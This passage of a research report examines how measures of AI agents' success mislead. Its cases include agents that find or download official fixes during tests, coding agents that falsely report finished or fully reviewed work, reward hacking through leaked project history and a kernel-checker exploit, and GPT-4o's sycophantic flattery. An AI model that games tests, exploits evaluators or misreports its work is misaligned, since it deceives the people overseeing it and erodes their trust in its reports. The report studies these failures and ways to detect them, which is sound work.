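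Comparing results on older and newer tasks gives only a rough idea of how much memory contributes to success. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about equally well on tasks from before and after the start of that year, though no model solved more than a few per cent of either. In May 2025, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* reported a success rate of 43.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and at most 19.25 per cent on newer issues. Memory may account for part of that difference, but experts had removed many unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the newer issues may also be harder. The best agent solved 23.0 per cent of new issues from the original 12 projects and 18.9 per cent of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally simpler. This suggests that familiar code helps, but by much less than the gap between SWE-bench Verified and the newer issues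 would imply.

An agent can also find the answer during the test. When Le and colleagues left web search on, one agent had downloaded the official fix by its fourth action. Another searched the project's history for an earlier repair of a similar fault and copied it almost line for line, as a human programmer might have done. A third could read the grader's files and submitted a patch identical to the official one. Researchers have also obtained top scores on several agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. A sudden jump in a model's score, like the one the AI company Poolside reported, is a good reason to look for such shortcuts.

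Stricter grading doesn't solve this problem, because copied fixes are usually correct. They would pass stronger tests, and a maintainer would merge them. The score is misleading only when it is used to predict how the agent will do on a fault that nobody has fixed yet.

*PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3 per cent of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, a benchmark of public security bugs that checks whether one known input still causes a crash. The model may have reproduced the developers' patches from memory, or it may have stopped the crash without fixing the cause. More tests on the same bugs would expose patches that only stop the crash, but measuring how much of the score came from memory would require testing the model on unpublished bugs.

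## Agents' reports of success compared with the record

If nobody has written tests for a task, a person who gives a coding agent several hours of work often has little except the agent's report to judge the result by. Another agent that continues the task later may have only that report.

### Done, reported, believed and supported

Suppose an agent changes one function in the calendar program, tries one date, and reports that appointments now keep their times when the clocks change. This raises four separate questions: whether the calendar works, whether the agent reported that it works, whether the agent believes it works, and whether its checks give good grounds for saying so. The repair may work on every date, in which case the report is true but unsupported, because the agent tried only one. If the agent had instead tried fifty dates but missed a fault in a time zone it had no reason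 to consider, its report would be false despite being well supported.

A false report is an honest error if the agent believes it on good grounds, overconfident if the agent believes it more firmly than its checks justify, and deceptive if the agent doesn't believe it and means to mislead. Researchers can read the commands an agent ran and their output, and can often find out whether the program works, so they can tell a well-grounded mistake from an unsupported claim. But an ordinary session record doesn't show what the agent believed, so researchers can't use it to tell overconfidence from deception.

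Experiments that change the incentive but keep the task the same can better distinguish confusion from a response to the incentive. Højmark and colleagues tested a late o3 checkpoint that broke its promise mostly when it had learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task, and simple confusion can't explain that pattern. The studies of work reports don't include such a comparison.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided the question of belief altogether. They asked whether an agent reported work that, according to the log of its own actions, it hadn't done. Twelve models reviewed sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of proofs, which were small enough for every model to read in full. The standard was lenient, since an agent only had to see one distinctive line of a file for the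 file to count as read. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 reviews:

| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It had covered everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Some files were left out | 152 | 19.6% |

Some misleading reports falsely claimed full coverage, and others just omitted the gap. Grok-4.6 made a false claim after only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, but omitted the gap after another 54. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim after 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews, and its other reports all mentioned the gap. Counting only false claims would make Grok-4.6 look far more honest than Opus 5, although it gave misleading reports after 76 per cent of its incomplete reviews, compared with 59 per cent for Opus 5.

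Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. The false claims could be deception, since each agent had the log of its actions available. But a model can also lose track of a long session, or pass on without checking what it was told by a subagent (a second agent it gave some of the reading to).

### Reports from real projects

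The best evidence on everyday work comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, by Yang, He and colleagues (November 2026). They used SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between coding agents and developers who had agreed to log their sessions in public projects. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it identifiably went beyond what the record could establish. The absence of a test didn't by itself make a claim unfaithful.

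To find out how common unfaithful claims are, the researchers picked 500 sessions at random, took one report from each session that had any, and kept the 435 reports that described work. One author labelled the reports and another checked the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24 per cent) and three or more in 57.

This figure could be too high or too low as an estimate for all reports. Yang and colleagues didn't count claims as unfaithful when the evidence needed to check them was missing. They also took one report per session, which gives reports from short sessions more weight than they would have in a random sample of reports. The figure is not a failure rate, because a long report about good work counts as unfaithful if it gets one detail wrong.

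They used a different sample to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. It consisted of cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected it. They could classify 339 claims, some of them in more than one way:

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" but had sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
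| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented an untested suspicion about an audio component as the cause of a fault |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that its fix was running and healthy, but the health check was for an older version |

Most of these agents had done real work. The one that reported "Done" had combined the changes correctly and passed 225 tests. Another agent rebuilt a plugin and started it in 19 milliseconds, using a stand-in for the program it was meant to connect to. The agent told the user that the plugin would now start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Passing tests don't guarantee that an agent's report is accurate or that maintainers will accept its patch.

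### What complaints leave out

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (May 2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. After a second pass removed poorly supported cases, 16,118 episodes remained. Two experts reviewed 200 of them and judged 93 per cent to be genuine. The agent reported inaccurately on its own work in 22.58 per cent of the episodes, or about 3,640.

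This figure is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared with the 37.24 per cent, which is a share of reports. The episodes don't include false reports that nobody noticed or that the developer corrected without comment.

Finding errors through user complaints can also distort the apparent mix of errors. Suppose agents make 500 false claims that a feature works and give 500 false explanations of why it had broken. Users discover 60 per cent of the false claims, because they try the feature, but only 10 per cent of the false explanations. If they complain about every error they discover, false claims about features make up 300 of the 350 complaints, or 86 per cent, but only half of the errors. The 69.3 per cent figure for overstated success may be too high for this reason. Requiring the agent to admit the problem excludes further cases.

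Trends in complaints are just as easy to misread. Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but this doesn't show that agents misreport more often, because the number of episodes per user message fell over the same period. For example, if 20 of 100 complaints concern false reports one month and 15 of 50 do so a year later, the share has risen from 20 to 30 per cent while the number has fallen by a quarter.

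Complaints are better suited to showing how much work a false report causes once somebody notices it. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out the problem took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. A tenth took more than half an hour.

### How much a claim of success is worth

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) used hidden checks to test nine models on 69 long programming tasks. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, such as upgrading an interpreter from one version of a programming language to the next, and each step starts from the code the agent wrote earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 classified a sample of 2,157 final reports without being told whether the steps had passed. Agents reported the step as complete and mentioned no shortcoming in 73 per cent of the steps they passed and 52 per cent of those they failed.

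Bayes' rule gives the value of such a report as evidence. If a step is equally likely to pass or fail before anyone reads the report, then afterwards

P(passed | reported complete) = (0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.52 × 0.5) = 0.58

An agent's unqualified report of completion raises a 50 per cent chance that a step succeeded to only 58 per cent. In the benchmark, agents passed 35 per cent of steps, and such a report raises the chance of success to 43 per cent, so more than half of the steps reported this way had failed.

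*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng et al., 2026) tested two agents, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on controlling robot arms in simulated tasks such as building a house of blocks from a picture. An attempt ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of time or turns, and a separate program checked whether it had succeeded. Claude Code declared completion in 82.1 per cent of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9 per cent. The other published rates imply that both also declared completion in nearly all their successful attempts.

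| | Success rate | Claimed completion after success | Claimed completion after failure | Success rate when completion claimed | Starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step SWE, nine models | 35% | 73% | 52% | 43% | 58% |
| RUIBench, Claude Code | 70% | Nearly 100% | 82.1% | 74% | 55% |
| RUIBench, Codex | 72% | Nearly 100% | 70.9% | 78% | 59% |

Most of the robot agents' claims of success were true, but mainly because most attempts succeeded. The success rate was only 4 to 6 percentage points higher when an agent claimed success than it was overall. A missing claim was much stronger evidence, because an agent that didn't claim success had almost certainly failed, but claims were missing in fewer than one attempt in ten.

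A report of success is stronger evidence from some models than from others. In Multi-step SWE, Opus 5.5 failed 43 per cent of its steps overall and 26 per cent of those it reported as complete without a shortcoming. If a step had an even chance of having succeeded, such a report would raise that chance to about 68 per cent. For Grok 4.7 the failure rates were 86 and 82 per cent, and the same report would raise an even chance to only about 58 per cent.

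The 52 per cent measures how uninformative the reports are, which is different from the rate at which agents mislead. On some steps the agent has to make code faster, and it passes only if its code runs faster than a reference solution. In 88.2 per cent of the failures on those steps, the code gave correct results but was too slow, so the agent may have accurately reported that it had made the code faster. Most steps also retest earlier behaviour, so an agent can describe its new work correctly and still fail because of an old fault.

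A stricter definition of a false report gives much lower figures. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with their own records. The records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve an existing agent. They contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

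Yet the newly built agents mostly performed poorly, averaging 11.2 out of 100 on cases their builders hadn't seen. In eleven builds, the last score on the two visible examples was at least 90, but those agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. A builder could therefore accurately report passing both examples and still have produced a poor agent. Of 33 finished agents that were modified versions of existing ones, 13 reported outcomes that conflicted with their own logs or with the state of the system.

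### Why agents stop too soon

Lack of time explains few of the failures in Multi-step SWE. Only 12 per cent of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit, and for six of the nine models the median failed step left more than an hour unused. Passing and failing sessions on the same step lasted about equally long. In about a quarter of failures, the agent listed specific problems and stopped anyway. The agents usually stopped because they judged the work finished or good enough, though it is unclear whether more work would have helped.

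Agents often based that judgement on tests they had written themselves. If an agent misreads a specification, its tests will contain the same mistake, so its incorrect code will pass them. Qwen 3.8 Max, for example, reversed the order of two arguments in an email command to match its own test, although the correct order was in a document in its workspace. Public tests can also be misleading if they barely cover the difficult part of a task. One agent's page-layout program passed every public test but failed on the hidden tests. Only 2 of the public tests concerned floating elements, compared with 22 of the hidden ones.

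In runs that passed the same steps, the agent more often checked its program against something independent of its own expectations. One agent found an outside test suite for secure connections, ran it and fixed the faults it revealed. An agent that failed had tried its program with only one other implementation.

Agents also explain away evidence of a fault. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's program produced an invalid number where the documentation specified zero. The agent accepted the result because the inherited code behaved the same way, and it stopped with more than three hours left. In another run, a type checker flagged 11 methods and Claude Fable 5.1 decided they were acceptable. These examples come from selected sessions, so they don't establish how often each mistake occurs.

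When robot agents falsely claimed success, they had often already received evidence of the failure. Bai and colleagues took the false completion claims from 23 tasks and showed a fresh copy of a model only the final camera images that the agent had already received. It recognised the failure in 70.2 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 per cent of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model, so the agent's ability to interpret images wasn't the main problem. Codex had made 92.1 per cent of these claims without taking another look. Before using such a judge, a developer would also need to know how often it rejects genuine successes.

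Checking each movement does not replace checking the whole task. When the robot's software reported failed grasps and placements to the agent, the success rate did not change. The share of failed attempts that the agent claimed to have completed fell from 87.5 to 81.2 per cent, or from 14 false claims to 13, with 60 attempts in each group.

False claims of success may be rarer when someone else can check the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer service, where a database shows whether an agent changed a booking or issued a refund. Agents claimed success in 45 per cent of their failures on airline tasks and 47 per cent on retail tasks, but in only 3 per cent on telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This is consistent with independent checks discouraging or correcting false claims,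 but the telephone tasks also differ in other ways, and they were the only set with such checks.

### When the evaluator reads the report

Many developers use a language model to judge whether an agent succeeded, and the judge's input usually includes the agent's closing message. Training against such a judge could reward an agent for writing "your refund has been processed" whether or not the refund went through, much as it could reward reassuring comments on wrong patches.

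Advani's results suggest that judges give credit for wording that claims completion. Five models judged customer-service sessions under several prompts. Advani measured their accuracy as the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. Judges gave sessions that contained such wording completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, whatever the outcome.

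In AppWorld, a second benchmark that Advani used, agents write no closing message, and the judges scored only 0.54. This score is weaker evidence than it looks because all the sessions in the comparison had failed. The judges had to decide whether each task was complete, so a perfect judge would answer no every time and also score about 0.5.

In August 2026, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues tried to make a judge harder to fool by automatically improving its written criteria (*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*). The judge graded sessions with known outcomes, then a model read the sessions the judge got wrong and revised the criteria. The researchers repeated this process and kept the version of the criteria that agreed best with a separate set of outcomes.

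They tested the result on 62 new customer-service sessions, 52 of which had failed. The judge passed 9 of the failures with generic criteria and 6 with the revised criteria. In one of the three failures that it passed only with the generic criteria, the booking system had returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent had told the customer that the booking was successful.

Quinn and colleagues say the judge passed failures about half as often with the revised criteria, but a drop from 9 to 6 is a third. The difference in overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant, and they tried only one judge, an old model with 7 billion parameters. With either set of criteria, it passed only 2 of the 10 real successes, so real successes made up 2 of the 11 sessions it passed with the generic criteria and 2 of the 8 it passed with the revised ones. The three corrected verdicts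 illustrate the problem well but are little evidence that rewriting the criteria solves it.

None of these experiments trained an agent to please the judge. Yang and colleagues cite a case that comes closer, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict what a software tool would return. The model began to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. But persuasive wording doesn't always work. In another test they cite, fixed persuasive answers containing nothing about the task won less than 1 per cent of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

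Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the work and the report separately. An evaluator could pair the same work with an accurate report, an exaggerated one and an excessively cautious one. The work should get the same score each time, and the accurate report should score highest. The cautious report matters because if the score penalised only false claims, agents would learn to say as little as possible, and omissions like Grok-4.6's would go unpunished.

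### Checking each claim against the record

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check reports. It splits a report into claims and searches the session record up to the report for evidence for each one. The kinds of false claim found in the complaints guide the search. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

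They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. The published rates imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

FaithDetector found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60 per cent for the simple request, and raised fewer false alarms. It scored 93.06 per cent against 80.42 on the paper's main measure, macro-F1, which combines missed claims and false alarms and gives faithful and unfaithful claims equal weight. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list that loads more items as the user scrolls. FaithDetector detected that the code used a "Load more" button instead, which the simple request missed.

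Some false alarms occurred because the detector required too much proof. For example, it flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The file hadn't been there before and the command normally creates it, so the human labellers accepted the claim.

This result is much better than those of the judges that read customer-service sessions, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Checking a specific claim against a specific command should be easier than deciding whether a whole task succeeded. But the same team defined the categories, labelled the reports and built the detector, so the labels and the detector may share mistakes. False claims that the labelling never picked out don't count as misses. The detector also can't find a fault that left no trace in the record, so a report it clears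 may still describe a broken program.

Yang and colleagues also warn that agents might learn to evade the detector if developers used it as a training reward.

### People's reports of their own speed

People can misjudge their own work just as badly. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

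The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, and even the lower end is far from what the programmers believed. They were skilled, knew the code and had no obvious reason to mislead the researchers, yet a company that asked them whether AI was saving time would have got a sincere but wrong answer.

METR has since found signs that AI now saves time. In February 2026 it reported on a larger trial, begun in 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took about 18 per cent less time for programmers who had been in the first trial and 4 per cent less for new recruits, although a small slowdown remained possible for both groups. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't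 want to do without it. The tools have probably improved, but a real speed-up doesn't show that programmers have become better at estimating how much time they save.

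## Reports from training runs and product releases

Developers sometimes publish an account of a training run or release that went wrong. These reports can show that a proxy failed in real work, where nobody had planted a flaw in the grader, and they usually explain how people noticed. They can't show how often proxies fail, because they leave out similar runs that went well and failures that nobody noticed. Estimating that rate requires a systematic study such as *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which analyses thousands of agents' attempts to improve programs and checks the results on a separate, more realistic set of tasks.

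### Five rewards in one sum

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a model with 4 billion parameters that learned to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Verma wanted correct answers, but also wanted the agent to search and use what it found instead of guessing from memory. The reward therefore had five components:

reward = correctness + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions

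Correctness runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for partly right answers. Grounding measures how much of the answer appears in the passages the agent retrieved. The other three are penalties for making many searches, repeating searches and writing malformed commands. As a reference measure, Verma used the share of exactly correct answers to held-out questions:

| Training step | Training score | Held-out accuracy | Other observations |
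|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Answers grew too long and hit the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Verma had doubled the length limit |

Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to about step 1,302, but in this timeline, accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. The training score itself collapsed at step 1,302.

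A plain sum allows this because each component pays out whether or not the answer is right. The total rises whenever the gain on the other four components exceeds the loss in correctness. For example, an agent can search once and copy a name from the first passage it finds, which is cheap, well-formed and fully grounded, but often wrong. Here is the arithmetic with invented scores, a weight of 0.4 on grounding, and answers that are either entirely right or entirely wrong:

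| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 27% | 20% |
| Grounding | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total penalties | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Plain sum | 0.27 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.27 | 0.20 + 0.36 − 0.06 = 0.50 |

Verma argues that adjusting the weights only moves the problem around. That is a little too strong, since a weight of 0.05 on grounding could never pay for more than 5 points of lost accuracy, though it would also give the agent little reason to use its sources. Verma's own remedy is to multiply the other components by a *gate* that depends on correctness:

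reward = F + F × σ(F) × (the other four components), where σ(F) = 1 / (1 + e^−F)

F is the correctness score. The gate, F × σ(F), is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.73 for a fully correct one, so a wrong answer gets no reward for being well grounded. In the invented example, if right and wrong answers score equally well on the other components, the gated reward falls from 0.27 to 0.24 as accuracy drops. The gate doesn't remove the trade-off completely, because the gated reward would have risen to 0.28 if accuracy had dropped only to 23 per cent.

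The plain sum explains the falling accuracy better than it explains the collapse. Verma blames the reward's structure for both, because the collapse came back after the length limit doubled. But in a later comparison, a run without the gate did worse but didn't collapse, while a run that rewarded only correctness collapsed by about step 600. The fall in accuracy is also less certain than it looks. Verma at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions from each dataset, and if both accuracy figures come from tests of that size on six datasets, the 6.9-point drop is only about 1.7 standard errors.

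Plotting the five components separately would have taken almost no effort and could have shown that correctness was falling while the total rose. More frequent accuracy tests would also have helped. The test at step 1,000 came about 300 steps before the collapse, but accuracy may have started falling almost 500 steps before that test.

### Twenty points over a weekend

In 2026, staff at Poolside found that their coding model, Laguna M.1, had gained about 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro during a weekend of reinforcement learning. Its score of about 64 per cent would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. The staff suspected reward hacking at once because other benchmarks showed no such jump (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026, *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*).

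Poolside wanted a model that could fix bugs by itself, and the proxy was again the share of patches that passed the tests. However, the agent's copies of the projects still contained the history of later changes, including the human fixes. In one session, the agent searched that history for a function name, found the change that had fixed the bug, and opened it.

Poolside deleted the later history, but when it read more sessions, it found that agents were looking for the answer in other ways. They tried to download the project from GitHub, or to get another version of the program from a package registry or web archive. Some of these attempts failed. Blocking GitHub was difficult because the benchmark software needed it to install other programs, and agents also had legitimate reasons to read code there.

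Some cases were hard to classify. On a graphics task from another benchmark, the agent found a published program that solved a similar problem and drew on it without copying it directly, as human programmers often do. Adams and colleagues also told the agent not to copy solutions, which reduced the cheating but didn't end it.

Poolside noticed the jump within days, but a public report had described the history leak in SWE-Bench Pro the year before. Checking the benchmark's known faults before the run would have prevented the first exploit. Reading a few successful sessions would probably have revealed it too. If copying explains the whole jump, it accounts for about 20 of every 64 passes, and a random sample of ten passing sessions would include at least one case 98 per cent of the time. A sample of that size would catch a shortcut behind only 1 pass in 100 about 10 per cent of the time.

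Other developers' models also score lower when the answers are harder to reach. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reran SWE-Bench Pro in a stricter setup. Scores fell by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.1 points for Opus 4.8, and 20.7 points for Cursor's own Composer 2.5. The stricter setup may also have removed some legitimate help, so copying may not explain all of each drop.

### An update that users liked

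In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning its responses were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger, and it provided them.

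OpenAI used several proxies for its goal of a model that helps people. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, the company ran automatic tests and an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their responses with those of other users. The results of both looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

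The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison had criticised that account as "relatively thin", and in *2nd May 2025* (2025) he welcomed the much fuller one that followed. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes to user feedback, memory and training data that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. Together they may have weakened the main reward, which had been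 keeping sycophancy in check. Only the second account mentions the testers' doubts.

OpenAI presents this as an early assessment, and neither account includes figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. According to the fuller account, the A/B test measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the training reward. This was a weakness in the test design, because if training had taught the model to please users in the moment, it would be expected to do well in the test whether or not its answers were better for them.

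The testers had voiced their unease before the release. A direct test for sycophancy would have been more conclusive, but OpenAI's release process didn't include one, even though the company had already discussed the risk. Such a test could ask the model to judge the same business plan twice, once for a user who loves the plan and once for a user who doubts it. If the model praises the plan to the first user and criticises it to the second, it is agreeing with the users rather than judging the plan.

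### GPU code that was too fast

A *kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the computing in machine learning. In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced a system in which language models wrote kernels, tested them and revised the fastest ones that passed a correctness check. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks. A few kernels appeared to run at least 50 times as fast as PyTorch. The headline claim was for a much larger speedup than the median, as in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

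Sakana wanted kernels that did the same calculation faster. Its proxy was the measured speed of kernels that passed the correctness check. The company published the kernels along with the paper, and outside programmers soon ran them. One reported that Sakana's code was three times slower than the standard code, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a reposted news report. Another found that the system had exploited a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation program that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Within about two days of the announcement, Sakana had apologised and promised to revise its results.

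A commentator quoted on the Scrapbox page *AI CUDA Engineer* guessed that the check had accepted results left over from the preceding calculation. If the evaluation program first computes the right answer with PyTorch and then reuses the same memory, a kernel that does nothing may appear to return that answer, and it would be extremely fast. A search that keeps the fastest kernels would therefore tend to select kernels that don't do the calculation.

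The company's statement refers to "a number of cases", and the amended paper refers to a small percentage. Even a small percentage of false speedups can largely determine the reported result. If 1 per cent of the 17,481 kernels that passed had used the exploit, those 175 or so kernels would probably be among the fastest. The effect also depends on which average is used. If nine tasks have a speedup of 1.5 and a tenth task has a false speedup of 100, the median is 1.5 but the mean is 11.4.

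Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) presented a revised system in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. On 200 of the original tasks, its average speedup was 3.13 times, but only 1.49 times after they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels had achieved false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Many of the loopholes were in the tasks themselves. For example, if all the correct outputs are close to zero, a kernel that always returns zero can pass because the checker allows for small rounding errors. The revised system used newer models, so the two averages don't measure how much the original results were inflated.

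Sakana had several earlier clues. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the company had run its speed test twice and got wildly different results. Six days before the announcement, METR had published work identifying problems with about 40 of the benchmark's tasks. The February paper cites that work but keeps all the tasks so that its results remain comparable with earlier ones. Lange, Prasad and colleagues checked their top kernels for accuracy and obvious exploits but evidently missed the problem.

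Sakana's published kernels still needed checking a year later. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses them as a comparison on 59 tasks. For each task, it starts with the fastest supposedly correct kernel, rejects it if a reviewing model flags it for gaming the test or just calling PyTorch, and then tries the next fastest.

### How the problems came to light

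| Case | What people noticed first | When | What was available sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent | Lower accuracy on held-out questions | Up to about 500 steps after the decline began | Separate plots of the five components |
| Poolside | A jump that other benchmarks didn't show | After a weekend | A public report of the leak from the year before |
| GPT-4o | Users' complaints and early usage | Two days after the full release | Testers' unease |
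| Sakana AI | Slow or faulty kernels when outsiders ran them | Within about two days of publication | Conflicting speed tests and METR's findings |

An implausibly good result was a clue at Poolside and should have been one at Sakana. There was no such clue with the search agent, whose score of 0.50 was unremarkable, or with GPT-4o, whose trial results were merely good. What counts as implausible also changes quickly. Poolside's 64 per cent would have led the leaderboard in May 2026, but by July, when OpenAI published its audit of the same benchmark, the best score was 80.3 per cent. The lack of improvement on other benchmarks was better evidence because it didn't depend on anyone's expectations of the model.

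People found Sakana's exploit and Poolside's later leaks by reading or running the outputs, and the users who complained about GPT-4o had read its replies. Sakana had also inspected its best kernels but missed the exploit. Outsiders may have succeeded because there were more of them, or because they doubted the result from the start.

Expert testers felt uneasy before the release only in the GPT-4o case, although the suspicion at Poolside was similar. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have doubts about updates that turn out well. If they doubt every update, their unease about this one was little use as a warning. Hindsight also makes the other missed clues look more obvious, since any large project produces odd measurements and most of them don't indicate a problem.

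The cases are also a selected group, because they include only failures that somebody noticed and was willing to describe. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects many more cases but has the same limitation. People are more likely to notice a shortcut that adds 20 points to a score than one that adds 2, which can pass for ordinary progress. Implausible results are therefore probably more common among published cases than among all failures.

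The four cases show that each of these clues can expose a problem that the main score doesn't show, so the clues are worth looking for, especially when that takes little effort. Four cases can't establish how many failures the clues would catch or how many false alarms they would raise. Measuring that, for informal clues or for formal warning signals, would require following a set of runs from the start, including the ones that turn out well.

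## Estimating the gap from a small sample of true outcomes

Teams can check a proxy by scoring a random sample of the work with both the proxy and the reference measure, then counting the disagreements. This is more dependable than relying on odd results or testers' unease, which may not reveal that the proxy has gone wrong. Because the reference measure is costly, teams need to know how small the sample can be.

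### Scoring the same items twice

Suppose maintainers review 100 randomly chosen patches that the tests have already graded. If a is the share of false passes, b the share of false fails and n the number of patches, then

gap = a − b

standard error = √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

The standard error is the typical error from checking only a sample. With 20 false passes and no false fails, the gap is 20 points and the standard error is √(0.16/100), or 4 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 12 to 28 points. With 25 false passes and 5 false fails, the gap is still 20 points, but the standard error rises to 5.1 points because the tests and maintainers disagree on more patches. If the team had run the tests on one batch of 100 patches and sent a different batch to the maintainers, the standard error would be 6.8 points, because one batch may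 be easier than the other.

A standard error of 4 points is small enough to detect a gap of 20 points but not one of 5. A gap has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the tests and the maintainers disagree on 20 per cent of patches, detecting a 5-point gap with that probability takes about 620 reviews. If they disagree on only 5 per cent, and every disagreement is a false pass, it takes about 150.

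Divergence is a change in the gap, so it is harder to detect than the gap itself. If all the errors are false passes, detecting growth from 20 to 25 percentage points takes about 1,090 reviews at each of two checkpoints. A team that can do only 100 reviews per checkpoint will usually detect growth only once it reaches about 18 points.

### Checking more of the highest scores

Training and selection push a model towards the outputs that score highest, so errors among those outputs do the most damage. A plain random sample contains few of them. A team can check more of them and then weight the results to undo the imbalance. Here is an invented example with 10,000 patches that a model judge has scored:

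| | Patches | Checked | False passes found | Patches that each checked one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring tenth | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| The rest | 9,000 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Counting all 200 checked patches equally would give a false pass rate of 25 per cent. The weighted rate is (40 × 10 + 10 × 90) / 10,000, or 13 per cent. Its standard error is 2.7 points, slightly higher than the 2.4 points from a plain random sample of 200. But a plain sample would include only about 20 patches from the top tenth, so its estimate for that group would have a standard error of 11 points instead of 4.9.

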